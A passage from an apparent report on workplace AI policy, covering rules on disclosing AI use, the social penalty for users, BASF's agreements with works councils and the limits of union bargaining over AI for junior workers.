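Rules that make employees disclose their own AI use are riskier for the employees, given the social penalty found in experiments. A rule for everyone would at least stop people from gaining an advantage by hiding their use. But it would expose every user to that penalty, and some would break the rule to avoid it. The experiments tested how people judge individual AI users and did not test how a company-wide rule would work.

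Some organisations, however, count employees' use of AI in performance reviews, which Tinkoff and colleagues list among the practices more common at high-performing organisations. A junior employee in such a firm could lose her colleagues' respect if she uses AI and her manager's approval if she avoids it. Firms could reduce this conflict by recording AI use only for the person who has to check the work, and by judging juniors on how well they can explain and defend the result.

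Employers can't settle every question of credit. The scientists at Argonne publish in journals that have their own rules on AI, and the scientists' reputations depend on readers outside the laboratory. Even if the laboratory set a fair rule for internal reports, its scientists could still be unsure what a publication will be worth in five years.

### Agreements with unions and works councils

The chemicals company BASF has agreed with its works councils on a general reskilling programme covering technical and personal skills, and its Data & AI Academy adds training specific to AI. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO also report that BASF ensures each use of AI tools is in line with the views of employee representatives. Discussing each use separately should help to identify changes in tasks, since the same assistant can change work far more in one department than in another.

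BASF is based in Germany, where works councils have strong legal rights, so the law may require some of this anyway. The case study is brief. It describes no use of AI that employee representatives rejected or changed, and it gives no figures on skills, pay or job satisfaction, so the effect of this negotiated practice on workers remains unknown.

Agreements reflect the bargaining power of the people who make them. The Hollywood writers, whom studios couldn't easily replace, won theirs after a strike of almost five months. Ten junior lawyers have much less power, particularly if the partners believe AI could do most of the juniors' work. An agreement may also protect current members better than newcomers. For example, the rule that studios couldn't make a writer use AI didn't help people whom no studio hired.

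Employee representatives can at least raise problems that no individual would report. Among the few companies with a way to complain about AI, 26% rely on a general whistleblowing channel, which suits an employee who has seen her employer break a rule. But a junior who writes four contracts a month instead of 20 has no misconduct to report, and she may not know how many contracts juniors used to write. A works council that asks for these figures every year could notice the drop before she does.
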